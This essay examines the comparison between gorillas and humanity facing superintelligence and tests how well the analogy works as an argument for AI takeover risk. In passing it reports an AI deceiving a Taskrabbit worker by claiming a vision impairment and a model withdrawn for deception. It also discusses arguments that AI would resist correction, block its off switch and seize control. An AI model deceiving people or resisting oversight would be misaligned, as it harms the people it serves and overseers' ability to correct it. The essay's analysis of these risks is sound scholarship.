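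*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) uses apes twice in its first chapter, in opposite roles. Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on superintelligence since 2001, and they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their introduction uses precedents other than apes to prepare readers for sudden change, including the microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen 2.5 billion years ago and poisoned most existing life.

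The chapter opens with a parable in which gods play a game, each sponsoring a family of living things. About two million years ago, the hominid-god announces that the game is nearly won. The others are baffled. The scorpion-god points out that hominids have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god doesn't see how an animal could think its way into orbit, since its metabolism doesn't make rocket fuel.

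The ape wins in this story, and readers are in the position of the gods who couldn't foresee it. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore make a point that the gorilla comparison illustrates poorly. Someone observing an early hominid would have had no idea what its brain would lead to, so people's inability today to picture how a machine would gain power is weak evidence that it couldn't.

They then define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome, and list the advantages that machines have over brains, such as speed, memory and the ability to copy a successful mind. Real apes appear only in one sentence near the end of the chapter, where they write that individual chimpanzees sometimes kill individual humans, but humans are the ones trying to save chimpanzees from "being accidentally extinguished". Bostrom grants in his preface that other animals are stronger.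 They go further by admitting that a chimpanzee can kill a person, which makes it clear that the human advantage belongs to the species and its technology. The word "accidentally" also matches Price's argument that apes suffer more from human indifference than from hostility.

The next chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", contradicts the claim that Russell and Norvig rely on after their gorilla comparison, that people design AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers understand the process that produces a modern AI but know little about what happens inside it. Nobody picks the AI's billions of numbers by hand, and hardly anybody looks at them. A program starts with more or less random values and repeatedly adjusts each one in whatever direction makes the output slightly less wrong.

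If that is right, the redesign Russell and Norvig want is much further off than their textbook implies. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that work on AI should stop, an option the textbook raises and then drops, and they call one of their last chapters "Shut It Down". The comparison with apes is compatible with either redesigning AI or stopping work on it, and the choice depends on how well engineers can control what they build.

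### Introductions on the web

The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has rewritten its introduction to AI risk several times, and the apes have become less prominent. Robert Wiblin's version, from about 2017, begins with the industrial and agricultural revolutions and mentions the gorillas a few paragraphs later, in a single sentence very close to Bostrom's. Wiblin then estimates that fewer than 100 people worldwide work on the problem.

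Wiblin's example of how AI could cause harm resembles the Midas story, though he doesn't name Midas. A pharmaceutical company gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer, and they design a drug that seems to prevent it very well. Years later the drug releases a poison that kills everyone who took it, because dead people don't get cancer. Wiblin compares the machine to a heat-seeking missile, which follows hot objects by design. His profile moves from gorillas to a disastrous wish, a sequence much like the one Russell and Norvig later used.

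By 2025, 80,000 Hours had replaced Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which has a different opening. It starts with an AI that could not solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and hired a worker through the online service Taskrabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the AI said that it had a vision impairment. Announcing the replacement, Zershaaneh Qureshi explained that the old article made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one draws on recent experimental evidence.

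The change probably happened mainly because writers gained examples that involved AI. In 2017, they had only the history of animals to show something more intelligent taking control from something less intelligent. By 2025, they could also describe a machine that had deceived a person. The Taskrabbit story shows much less power than the gorilla story, but it is about AI, so readers don't have to accept an analogy first.

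Animals do appear later in the 2025 profile, where 80,000 Hours considers whether a powerful AI might make a deal with people instead of disempowering them. The profile suggests that the AI might see little benefit in a deal, just as humans see no need to negotiate with wild animals before destroying their habitats. This is roughly Price's argument about gorillas, though the profile doesn't name a particular animal.

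The gorilla comparison would also fit the profile's main scenario poorly. In that scenario, hundreds of millions of copies of an AI system, each about as capable as a person, work throughout the economy and share hidden goals. They could defeat people by outnumbering and outworking them, even if no copy was much cleverer than a human. The comparison suggests a wide gap in intelligence, so a reader who starts with it may think that nothing can go wrong until AI is far more intelligent than people.

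In February 2026 Zershaaneh Qureshi published another introduction for the charity, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. It asks readers to imagine that they are hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago trying to picture a city or an aeroplane. Further down, it mentions the idea of AI as a "second species" as one of many arguments a writer could make, then sets out a different one that 80,000 Hours finds more compelling. In this argument, AI could replace human labour and so transform society very quickly, which would bring several dangers at once. The only ape in the article is a chimpanzee, in an aside saying that AI might one day do work as far beyond human abilities as calculus is beyond a chimpanzee's. The comparison illustrates a difference in ability and doesn't mention the chimpanzee's dependence on humans.

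MIRI published its own long introduction, *The Problem*, on its website in February 2025. It starts with the stated aims of AI companies and a statement on extinction risk that many senior researchers signed. The essay, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, makes the second species argument almost word for word when it warns about a machine that behaves like "a new intelligent species" indifferent to human life. Its example is the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without a thought, rather than gorillas.

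*The Problem* uses other animals for some of its arguments. Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superior machine would still gain from trading with people. The essay counters this with the example of horses, which humans stopped "trading" with once they had cars, turning the surplus horses into glue. To show that good behaviour in training is not the same as good values, the essay uses a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer but may do so if nobody feeds it. Gorillas would suit both arguments less well, because they never did work for people that a machine could take over, and nobody in Russell's story tried to train a human.

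MIRI's essay also rejects Midas as the main mechanism, arguing that developers are still very far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence because they can't reliably put any chosen goal into it. It does draw on Russell, who named the gorilla problem, citing his warning to the US Senate in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. It also cites a comparison he once made with chess programs, which doesn't involve gorillas. A chess program takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and it doesn't need to dislike the opponent to do so.

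### Talks, interviews and newsletters

Russell adjusts to his audience, and people who already accept the stakes don't need the gorillas to introduce them. He opened a July 2024 talk to AI safety researchers, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, with principles he thought most of them agreed on: people should plan for AI that exceeds human abilities, and human control is essential. He noted that some people would prefer a planet of intelligent machines without humans, and offered to take a vote on it.

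Russell used the gorilla problem to address the general public in December 2025, in an interview of just over two hours on *The Diary of a CEO*, a popular British podcast. Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of the episode, lists the gorilla problem fourth among 17 topics. The conversation first covers the crisis that might force governments to regulate AI, the reasons developers carry on despite the risk, and the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). Right after discussing the gorillas, Russell explains why nobody could simply switch off a superintelligence. Bostrom also moved from apes to the off switch in his 2015 talk.

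Another summary of the interview, TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, has him saying that humans branched off from gorillas "a few million years ago", which is vaguer than either of his published dates. TeamDay treats a different story as the most striking part of the interview. Russell recalled the head of a leading AI company telling him that the best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because only that would make governments act.

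By autumn 2026, interviewers could also ask Russell about a specific AI model. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* begins with OpenAI's decision the week before to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was deceptive. In his first quoted comment, Russell says the decision was overdue.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that guests on political podcasts compare people with animals before anyone has established what intelligence means. That may well be true of the podcasts he listens to, but it doesn't fit more careful uses of the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of a chapter on what intelligence is before they mention chimpanzees, and in Russell's interview the definition of general intelligence comes just before the gorillas.

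Cocke (2026), in the November newsletter *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, does put the apes first. He starts with a photograph of a western gorilla and a summary of Bostrom's preface, then turns to the COVID-19 pandemic and ChatGPT. His summary adds a claim that isn't in Bostrom's gorilla sentence, that the apes would stand no chance if humans decided to annihilate them. The claim is surely true, but it turns a comparison about dependence into one about deliberate killing. Price had introduced his gorillas to correct the idea that the danger is deliberate killing.

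### Is it a standard opening?

The best-known uses of the gorilla problem only partly support describing it as the standard way to begin an explanation of AI risk, as people who discuss it sometimes do.

| Text | Where the apes come | How much space they get | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | Preface | Part of a short argument | The human advantage of building the machine |
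| Russell's *Scientific American* article (2016) | First lines | An opening remark | Why advanced AI would be a problem |
| Wiblin (about 2017) | A few paragraphs in | One sentence | How few people work on safety |
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Fifth chapter | A section of its own | The King Midas problem |
| *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) | End of the first chapter | Two sentences | Design failure and King Midas |
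| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | End of the first chapter | One sentence, on chimpanzees | How engineers "grow" AI |
| Russell on *The Diary of a CEO* (2025) | Fourth of 17 topics | One topic in two hours | Why nobody could pull the plug |
| Cocke (2026) | First paragraph | Two paragraphs | The pandemic and ChatGPT |

The description was roughly right in the mid-2010s, when Bostrom, Russell and Wiblin all brought in gorillas at or near the start. Of the later texts in the table, only Cocke's begins with them, and he is retelling Bostrom. These texts are prominent works in English rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often lecturers or podcast guests start with gorillas. They do show that authors with plenty of space tend to put other things first, including Russell, who likes the image more than anyone.

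The image may be most useful when there is little room. Carlsmith uses the species comparison when he has only two sentences, and most of the texts in the table spend about that much on the apes, even when they run to hundreds of pages. In a short article those sentences have to go near the beginning, because they are most of the argument. A book can first explain what intelligence is and why machines might come to have more of it, so that the reader already knows what the gorillas are meant to illustrate.

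## What the comparison can and cannot prove

People draw at least four conclusions from the gorilla comparison, often without separating them. The mildest is that humans would depend on what a superintelligence chose to do. A stronger one is that humans might be unable to take back control. Some writers add that the outcome would probably be bad, and some conclude that nobody should build such a machine. One can accept the first conclusion and reject the last, as Russell does. Each of the four requires at least one premise that facts about apes cannot establish.

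| Conclusion | What it needs besides the comparison |
|---|---|
| Humans would depend on the machine's choices | The machine makes choices of its own, and its intelligence gives it power over things humans need |
| Humans might be unable to regain control | The machine would resist correction and might succeed |
| The outcome would probably be bad | What the machine wanted would usually conflict with what humans need |
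| People should not build such machines | The risk outweighs the benefits, nobody will find a safe design in time, and stopping is feasible |

Gorillas are one real case of a species living at the mercy of a more intelligent one, which is enough to prove that this can happen. Humans would depend on a machine in the same way only if it made choices and its intelligence gave it power over things like food, money or electricity. A program that only answered questions might leave people in charge, but people who followed all its answers would still end up depending on it.

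The apes give less support to the second conclusion, because gorillas never controlled humans, and nothing in their history resembles people trying to correct a machine they built. The argument also needs the premise that the machine would resist correction. Carlsmith's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), argues for this premise by contrasting AI with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A machine that plans ahead could usually achieve its objectives better with more power, almost whatever those objectives were, so it would have a reason to work against anyone trying to stop it. Since the conclusion is only that humans *might* fail, the premise only has to be a real possibility.

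Dependence on a more intelligent species does not determine how a species fares. Mountain gorillas have partly recovered since the 1980s, while Grauer's gorillas, their closest relatives, have declined steeply. The gap in intelligence with humans is presumably the same for both, but people wanted different things from the two forests and protected one better than the other. Anyone who expects a bad outcome from AI therefore needs a reason to think that machines would pursue the wrong goals, and Russell's reason is the King Midas problem.

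The last conclusion is a recommendation, so it also depends on a judgement about what is worth risking. The comparison with gorillas makes that judgement look easier than it is, because the arrival of humans brought gorillas almost nothing but harm, whereas people expect medicines and wealth from AI. Russell and Norvig regard a takeover by machines as a failure of design, and they would rather fix the design than give up the benefits.

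### The second species argument, step by step

The image is a short way of making the second species argument, which AI Impacts sets out in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. Therefore, if another "species" appears whose abilities exceed ours, people will no longer control the future, and most of its value will be gone.
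3. AI will overtake humans and become the most cognitively able "species".

The first step is to claim that when humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, humans usually get their way, and that they do so because they are more cognitively capable. Gorillas fit the pattern, since they have lost land to logging, farming and mining. It is harder to establish that cognitive ability is the reason. Humans don't win by strength, since gorillas are stronger, but explanations other than intelligence remain possible.

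Most of the trouble is in the word "therefore" at the start of the second step. If a runner won a race because she had trained harder than anyone else, it wouldn't follow that whoever trains hardest will win the next race, which might be over a different distance. Likewise, intelligence could be the reason humans dominate gorillas without being enough to make something more intelligent dominate humans. The second step also claims that the future would lose most of its value. The first step gives no reason to believe this, because it is only about who gets their way. Someone who thought that machines might run the world well could accept the claims about dominance and still reject the claim about value.

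The third step is a forecast about technology, and apes have no bearing on it.

AI Impacts objects that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term, and that a calculator is better than any human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* attributes human power mostly to language and accumulated technology, which developed through culture, rather than to the individual brain. Critics also argue that humans, unlike gorillas, can coordinate against a danger they see coming.

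Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a version of the argument that includes a premise missing from the three steps, which explains why there would be a conflict at all. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he says that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species. He proposes that humans and machines merge, perhaps through electrodes in the brain or perhaps just through very close friendships with chatbots. This is a fifth conclusion from much the same comparison, and it involves neither stopping work on AI nor keeping humans in charge of it.

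### Ngo's four premises

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo apparently named the second species argument. His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) begins with a short version of it that resembles the gorilla problem, and a footnote connects it to Russell. Ngo argues that AI will eventually be better than people at the tasks that keep them in control of the world, and that if it doesn't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

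Ngo thinks this argument is plausible but says it relies on "several vague concepts and intuitions". He spends most of the report, about 15,000 words long, on a more careful version. In this version, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
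3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, meaning that they aim at outcomes people wouldn't want and that pursuing them comes at the expense of what people do want.
4. The development of these AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The gorilla comparison makes the second and third premises easy to miss. Humans act on their own and pursue large projects that conflict with what gorillas need, and the story can leave this out because the audience already knows it. But machines might differ from humans in either respect. A reader who moves straight from the apes to AI has assumed that a very intelligent machine would be as ambitious as people are and would have goals incompatible with human interests.

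Stating the premises separately also lets readers disagree with part of the argument. Evidence that AI systems rarely pursue goals beyond the task in front of them would count against the second premise but not the first. Evidence that developers can reliably shape a system's goals would count against the third. It is hard to say which part of the gorilla comparison such evidence would change.

Ngo acknowledges that the premises are hard to establish. He thinks that existing theories of goal-directed behaviour give little help in predicting what goals an advanced AI would have. He also departs from the Midas story, since he regards the training objective as a tool for shaping a system's motivations, not as a specification of what the system will want. If he is right, the third premise could be true even if developers had specified the objective perfectly.

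In AI Impacts' version, humans *will* lose control, while Ngo describes what could happen unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. None of his premises implies that people should stop building AI.

Ngo still makes some use of the comparison with apes. He says he often compares AI development to the evolution of human intelligence because, although the two aren't fully analogous, humans are the best available example of general intelligence. He uses evolution as evidence on particular points, so his argument doesn't fail if one of the comparisons is poor.

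### An intuition pump

In an essay published in January 2024, Carlsmith instead reduces the second species argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." He says the argument is very far from airtight logic, but he likes it as an intuition pump, a story meant to prompt a judgement.

This is a reasonable way to use the comparison because its conclusion is modest. It can be sensible to fear something without having shown that it is likely. Carlsmith's example, that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, is likewise a recommendation for caution, not for stopping. But someone who has felt the fear may take it as support for one of the stronger conclusions.

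In his 2021 report, Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species is also limited, and it is debatable whether intelligence best explains the control humans do have. His most important reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI. He adds that this control may prove inadequate, and he finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering on that point.

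His own argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems would make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and use them. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some systems in use will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

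Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. The number is his subjective estimate, and he calls it highly unstable. But a reader who thinks it is too high or too low can identify which premise they dispute. The gorilla comparison doesn't allow this because it doesn't set out separate premises.

The second and third premises have no counterpart among the apes. Nobody stood to profit from creating the first humans or had to choose between a safe design and a cheaper one that only looked safe. If Carlsmith is right that these incentives are a large part of the danger, the gorilla comparison leaves out much of the reason people might build a machine they can't control.

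### What apes lack

All of these arguments are about losing control or power, but writers seldom say exactly what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the AI literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, and define being in control as being able to choose realistic goals that wouldn't come about anyway and reliably achieve them. Humans don't control the sunrise, because it would happen whatever they did. Someone hoping to win the lottery isn't in control either, because nobody can reliably win it without cheating.

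They argue that control requires four things. The controller must be able to set goals and change them later. It also needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. Third, it needs what engineers call requisite variety, a wide enough range of responses to cope with whatever gets in the way. Finally, where several people or subsystems are involved, their goals must be aligned well enough that they don't defeat one another.

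A gorilla has a fair amount of control over its daily life. It can look for food, build a nest and see off a rival. But gorillas lack control over the future of their forest and their species. Chin and colleagues emphasise that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at one level need not mean losing it at another. Gorillas can't set out to keep a valley free of mines for the next twenty years. They can't notice that their numbers are falling across a whole country or that a government has sold a logging concession, and separate groups can't agree on a plan. A silverback can charge at a hunter, but he can't close a road or stop a respiratory virus. Russell and Norvig's remark about the gorillas' lack of control is right about the future of the species, but not about a gorilla's daily life.

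Under this definition, a species can also do well without control, as long as someone else wants it to. Mountain gorillas recovered, but they did not set that goal or work towards it, so they have no more control than before.

Humans, unlike gorillas, start with all the abilities that control requires, at least to some degree. They can decide that they want to stay in charge, test AI systems, change or withdraw them, and act together through companies and governments, though often badly. Humans would have to lose these abilities to end up in the gorillas' position. The comparison can't show how that would happen, because gorillas never had these abilities.

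Chin and colleagues describe ways humans could lose control, several of which don't involve a superintelligence. Fake evidence made with AI could overwhelm the courts, and fake submissions could do the same to scientific journals. Judges and editors would then be less able to achieve their goals, even though no AI had taken over a court or a journal. Humans can therefore lose control without AI gaining it. Real gorillas are a good example, since a miner who clears their forest usually has no interest in running their lives.

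The framework also allows that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them. This resembles the distinction between supremacy and autonomy in Russell's statement of the gorilla problem. Gorillas have lost nearly all of both, so their case can't show whether a species could give up supremacy and keep autonomy.

### Russell's own test for analogies

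Russell studied when an analogy is valid as a student at Stanford, long before he used gorillas to explain AI risk. In a paper that came out of that work, *A Logical Approach To Reasoning By Analogy*, Davies and Russell (1987) wanted a computer program to draw conclusions by analogy only when those conclusions were justified.

Davies and Russell begin with an example in which Bob and John both own 1982 Mustangs of exactly the same type. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, it doesn't follow that Bob's is. The first argument is good and the second is bad because a car's make, model, year and condition determine its value but not its colour. Similarity alone can't explain the difference, since the two cars are equally similar in both arguments.

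They call this relation determination, meaning that one property fixes another as a general rule. In the simplest case, $P$ and $Q$ are properties that a thing either has or lacks. $P$ determines $Q$ if either everything with $P$ has $Q$ or nothing with $P$ has $Q$. A person can know that one of these is true without knowing which, and a single example with $P$ is then enough to find out.

The general definition also covers properties that come in more than two values, such as nationality. Written $P(x,y)$ for "case $x$ has the value $y$ of the first property" and $Q(x,z)$ for "case $x$ has the value $z$ of the second", it is:

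$$\forall y,z\;\Big[\,\exists x\,\big(P(x,y)\wedge Q(x,z)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\forall x\,\big(P(x,y)\Rightarrow Q(x,z)\big)\Big]$$

If one case has a given value of $P$ and a given value of $Q$, then every case with that value of $P$ also has that value of $Q$.

Davies and Russell illustrate the definition with a program that infers what language Jack speaks. Its data describe Jack as British, male and six feet tall. They also include Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height who speaks Italian, and Jill, a British woman two inches shorter who speaks English. The program uses the rule that nationality determines native language, except for the Swiss. It looks up Jack's nationality, finds that Jill is also British, and infers that Jack speaks English as she does. Giuseppe has more in common with Jack than Jill does, but sex and height aren't in the rule, so they don't affect the result.

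The rule alone would not have been enough, because it doesn't mention English. The program also needs the example of Jill. Davies and Russell insist on this, because the analogy would be redundant if a general rule already contained the answer.

### Applying the test to the gorillas

Davies and Russell's paper is about analogy in general, and the following application to the gorilla problem is not theirs. Each "case" here is a pair of parties, one less intelligent than the other.

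| | Language example | Gorilla problem |
|---|---|---|
| Known case | Jill | Gorillas and humans |
| New case | Jack | Humans and a superintelligence |
| First property ($P$) | Nationality | Relative intelligence |
| Second property ($Q$) | Native language | Who controls the less intelligent party's future |
| Rule needed | Nationality determines native language | Relative intelligence determines control |

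If the rule in the last column were true, the inference would be valid. Gorillas are much less intelligent than humans, and humans control the gorillas' future. Humans would be much less intelligent than a superintelligence, so the superintelligence would control the humans' future.

As it stands, the rule that the more intelligent species controls the less intelligent one is false. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but don't control them, and AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. The rule allows no exceptions, so either pair refutes it. The rule could be limited to gaps in intelligence the same size as the one between humans and gorillas. But it would then apply to AI only if the gap between a superintelligence and humans were also that size, and nobody has a scale for comparing the two gaps.

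Adding more properties to the rule works better, and Ngo's premises suggest which ones. Perhaps relative intelligence determines control only when the more intelligent party also pursues large-scale goals that conflict with the other's. Chimpanzees have no large-scale plans for mice, so they are no longer a counterexample. But the AI case then has to match the gorilla case on every property in the rule. Anyone drawing a conclusion about AI from the gorillas first has to show separately that a superintelligence would have large-scale goals and that these would conflict with human ones. Those claims make up most of Ngo's argument, so the gorillas support only the last step, from superior intelligence and conflicting goals to control.

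A worse problem for the comparison is that gorillas didn't design humans, as Russell conceded in 2017, whereas people do design AI, or at least the process that produces it. If that difference matters, any rule drawn from the gorillas' case has to include it, and the rule then implies nothing about AI. The rule can leave design out only if design makes no difference, which is exactly what people disagree about in the control problem. No known case could settle the disagreement, because every animal that people have bred or engineered is less intelligent than they are.

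The test also explains why the most moving parts of the image don't count as evidence. Gorillas have expressive faces and close families, and they share a recent ancestor with humans, but these similarities are as irrelevant to the argument as Jack and Giuseppe's height. If relative intelligence determined control, an octopus would be as good an example as a gorilla.

To conclude that the outcome would probably be bad, we would need a different rule, that relative intelligence determines how well the less intelligent party fares. The two eastern gorilla subspecies are enough to refute that rule, since one has recovered and the other has declined, although both live alongside humans.

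### How strict should the test be?

A defender of the gorilla comparison could object that hardly any useful analogy would pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) makes roughly this criticism of determination rules. In many cases, people don't know all the relevant properties, so they can't state the rule, and justifying a rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without any such rule, partly to discover effects that their theories didn't predict.

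One way to relax the test is to ask for a tendency instead of a rule without exceptions. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes uniformity, a statistical counterpart of determination. For the gorilla problem, the weaker claim would be that the much more intelligent party *usually* ends up in control. Chimpanzees and mice would then count against the claim without refuting it.

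The evidence for even this tendency is weaker than it looks. Gorillas, chimpanzees, horses and cattle all depend on humans, but because the dominant species is the same in every case, these examples are better evidence about humans than about intelligence. It is hard to see any tendency at all among pairs of animals that don't include humans, such as elephants and moths. Humans are the only species with advanced technology, so there is only one example of the kind of dominance that people fear from AI.

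The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that people often use an analogy only to persuade others to take an idea seriously. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that they turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they might have living creatures on them. These similarities did not show that there was life on other planets, but they made the question worth asking. The gorilla comparison does well by this standard. It describes a real case in which a more intelligent species came to control another's future, which gives people a reason to find out whether the same could happen to them.

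Testing an analogy takes evidence beyond the analogy itself. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed by analogy that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was a good painkiller. Nobody can run the final test on a superintelligence before one exists. To examine Ngo's premises, though, researchers can study whether weaker systems pursue goals of their own and whether they let people correct them.

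## What the image suggests without saying so

The gorilla comparison can lead people to believe things that Russell doesn't argue for, because a story about two species makes them easy to imagine. People may assume that AI will have urges of its own, as animals do, or that humans and machines are on opposing sides. They may also expect the machines to hate us, or decide that resistance would be useless.

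According to *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), an article on how people talk about generative AI, metaphors highlight some features of a subject and hide others, often without anyone noticing. In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI without trying to find the correct one. He recommends asking which features an analogy emphasises, which it hides, what follows from hiding them, and what other analogy could be used instead.

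Maas lists "animal" as a metaphor for AI, meaning something that can act on its own to some extent, is less competent than a person, and may deserve protection from abuse. In the gorilla comparison the animals stand for people, so the closest metaphors on Maas's list are AI as humanity's "successor" and AI as a "usurper" of human decisions. Scholars of metaphor have paid little attention to the metaphors used in AI safety. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), a survey of dozens of recent studies, found no academic analysis of them. Most of the close reading has come from people who are themselves arguing about AI risk.

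### A species with drives of its own

The image of AI as a second species suggests that AI will want to survive and spread, as animals do. Natural selection has given animals hunger, fear and an urge to reproduce. AI systems have no ancestors that survived to breed because they feared death, and whatever tendencies they have come from how developers train them. *Biology don't care* (2026), a post on the biology blog Pharyngula, complains that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology crudely and ignorantly.

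In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that utopians and doomsayers both wrongly treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they compare it to electricity and the internet. They say they are stating a worldview rather than answering every objection to it. But electricity doesn't make plans, so their comparisons also leave out a machine's ability to plan, which is what worries people like Russell.

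The argument for AI risk doesn't need animal drives. Carlsmith expected a machine to resist correction because a planner can usually achieve more if nobody stops it. Brock points out that software can select actions that lead to an outcome without caring about the outcome, and that resisting interruption wouldn't prove that it feared death. He means this as a warning against loose talk about machines, but it also counters the view that a machine without feelings can't be dangerous, since a machine that blocks its off switch only to finish a task is as hard to turn off as a frightened one.

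Some people who think of AI as a species conclude that it should take over. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition of AI successionists as people who consider AI "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to hold it back, even if humans go extinct. Torres objects to the label because it makes the view look rarer than it is. In Torres's account, many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Humans displaced gorillas from much of their forest, but that doesn't show that humans deserved to, so the gorilla comparison supports neither view.

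### Two opposing sides

Humans have never united against gorillas. Loggers, miners and hunters each want something different from the forest, and rangers are paid to keep all of them out. But the comparison has a stronger party and a weaker one, so it is natural to picture a contest between them.

AIs might not form a side either. The economist Robin Hanson argues that they wouldn't naturally unite against humans. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Machines built by rival companies for different purposes might have just as little in common.

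This is a good objection to stories in which all the machines rise up together. It is a weaker reason to think humans would be safe, because the gorillas lost most of their forest to people who weren't cooperating and were often competing. Competition may have made things worse for the gorillas, since a company that leaves a forest alone can expect another company to log it.

Talk of rivals could also do harm. *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series*, a reader's summary of several of Carlsmith's essays, raises the worry that people make conflict slightly more likely by treating it as more likely than it is. The effect is probably small, and saying nothing would be a serious mistake if conflict really were likely. Still, the worry gives speakers a reason to say what the two parties would fight over, so that the audience doesn't just assume that two intelligent species must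 fight.

### Harm without hatred

Price used gorillas to show that machines could do harm as a by-product, without being hostile. The comparison is a good corrective to films about robot armies when it comes with that explanation. If the explanation is left out, listeners may imagine the machines from those films instead, and Cocke's retelling is already about annihilation.

Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the fear of superintelligence but complains that people jump from "vastly more intelligent than us" to extermination as if the steps between were obvious. A machine that came to see humans as a threat could instead negotiate with us, deter us, manipulate us, or make itself indispensable or impossible to control. It could also leave, since the rest of the solar system has far more matter and energy than the Earth.

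He is right that extermination doesn't follow from intelligence, or even from a conflict of goals. But some of his alternatives are less comforting than he seems to think. If a machine manipulated people or put itself beyond their control, people would be in roughly the gorillas' position, alive but with no say over their future. His scenario also starts with a machine that regards humans as a threat, but loggers can destroy gorillas' habitat without feeling threatened by them.

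The gorillas' situation also gives a reason to doubt the argument about space. There is plenty of timber and farmland outside the forests where gorillas live, but people clear those forests anyway because they are nearby and the land is cheap. A machine that wanted ever more resources might start with the Earth for the same reason, even if it later went elsewhere.

### Brock's complaint about helplessness

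Brock's 2026 essay is mainly about a different suggestion, that the weaker party can do nothing. He traces it to a 2015 NPR interview in which Bostrom said that machines more intelligent than humans "could be very powerful relative to us" and gave the fate of the gorillas as his example. Brock replies that the gorilla example supplies "a picture of helplessness" but doesn't establish which capacities would make people helpless. To do that, a speaker would have to say what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

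The version that irritates Brock most goes from a machine being better at a task, to being generally smarter, to being able to pursue a future of its own choosing. Each step is a separate claim, which the word "smarter" obscures. Brock compares two definitions of intelligence to show how much the word can cover. For the AI researcher François Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bostrom's working definition is roughly the ability to find effective means to an end. A machine could do well by one definition and poorly by the other, so a podcast guest who ranks machines above humans should say which definition they are using.

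Bostrom's definition partly meets Brock's demand. A machine that was very good at finding means to its ends would presumably also be good at getting around people who obstructed it. It would still need money, equipment or human helpers, and the history of apes can't show how it would get them.

One question Brock wants podcast hosts to ask is which properties of the animal the guest is attributing to the software. But in the gorilla comparison the software takes the humans' place, so hosts should ask which *human* properties it would have. Bostrom's preface suggests some candidates, such as language, technology and complex social organisation. Hosts could then ask how much of each a machine has, or would need.

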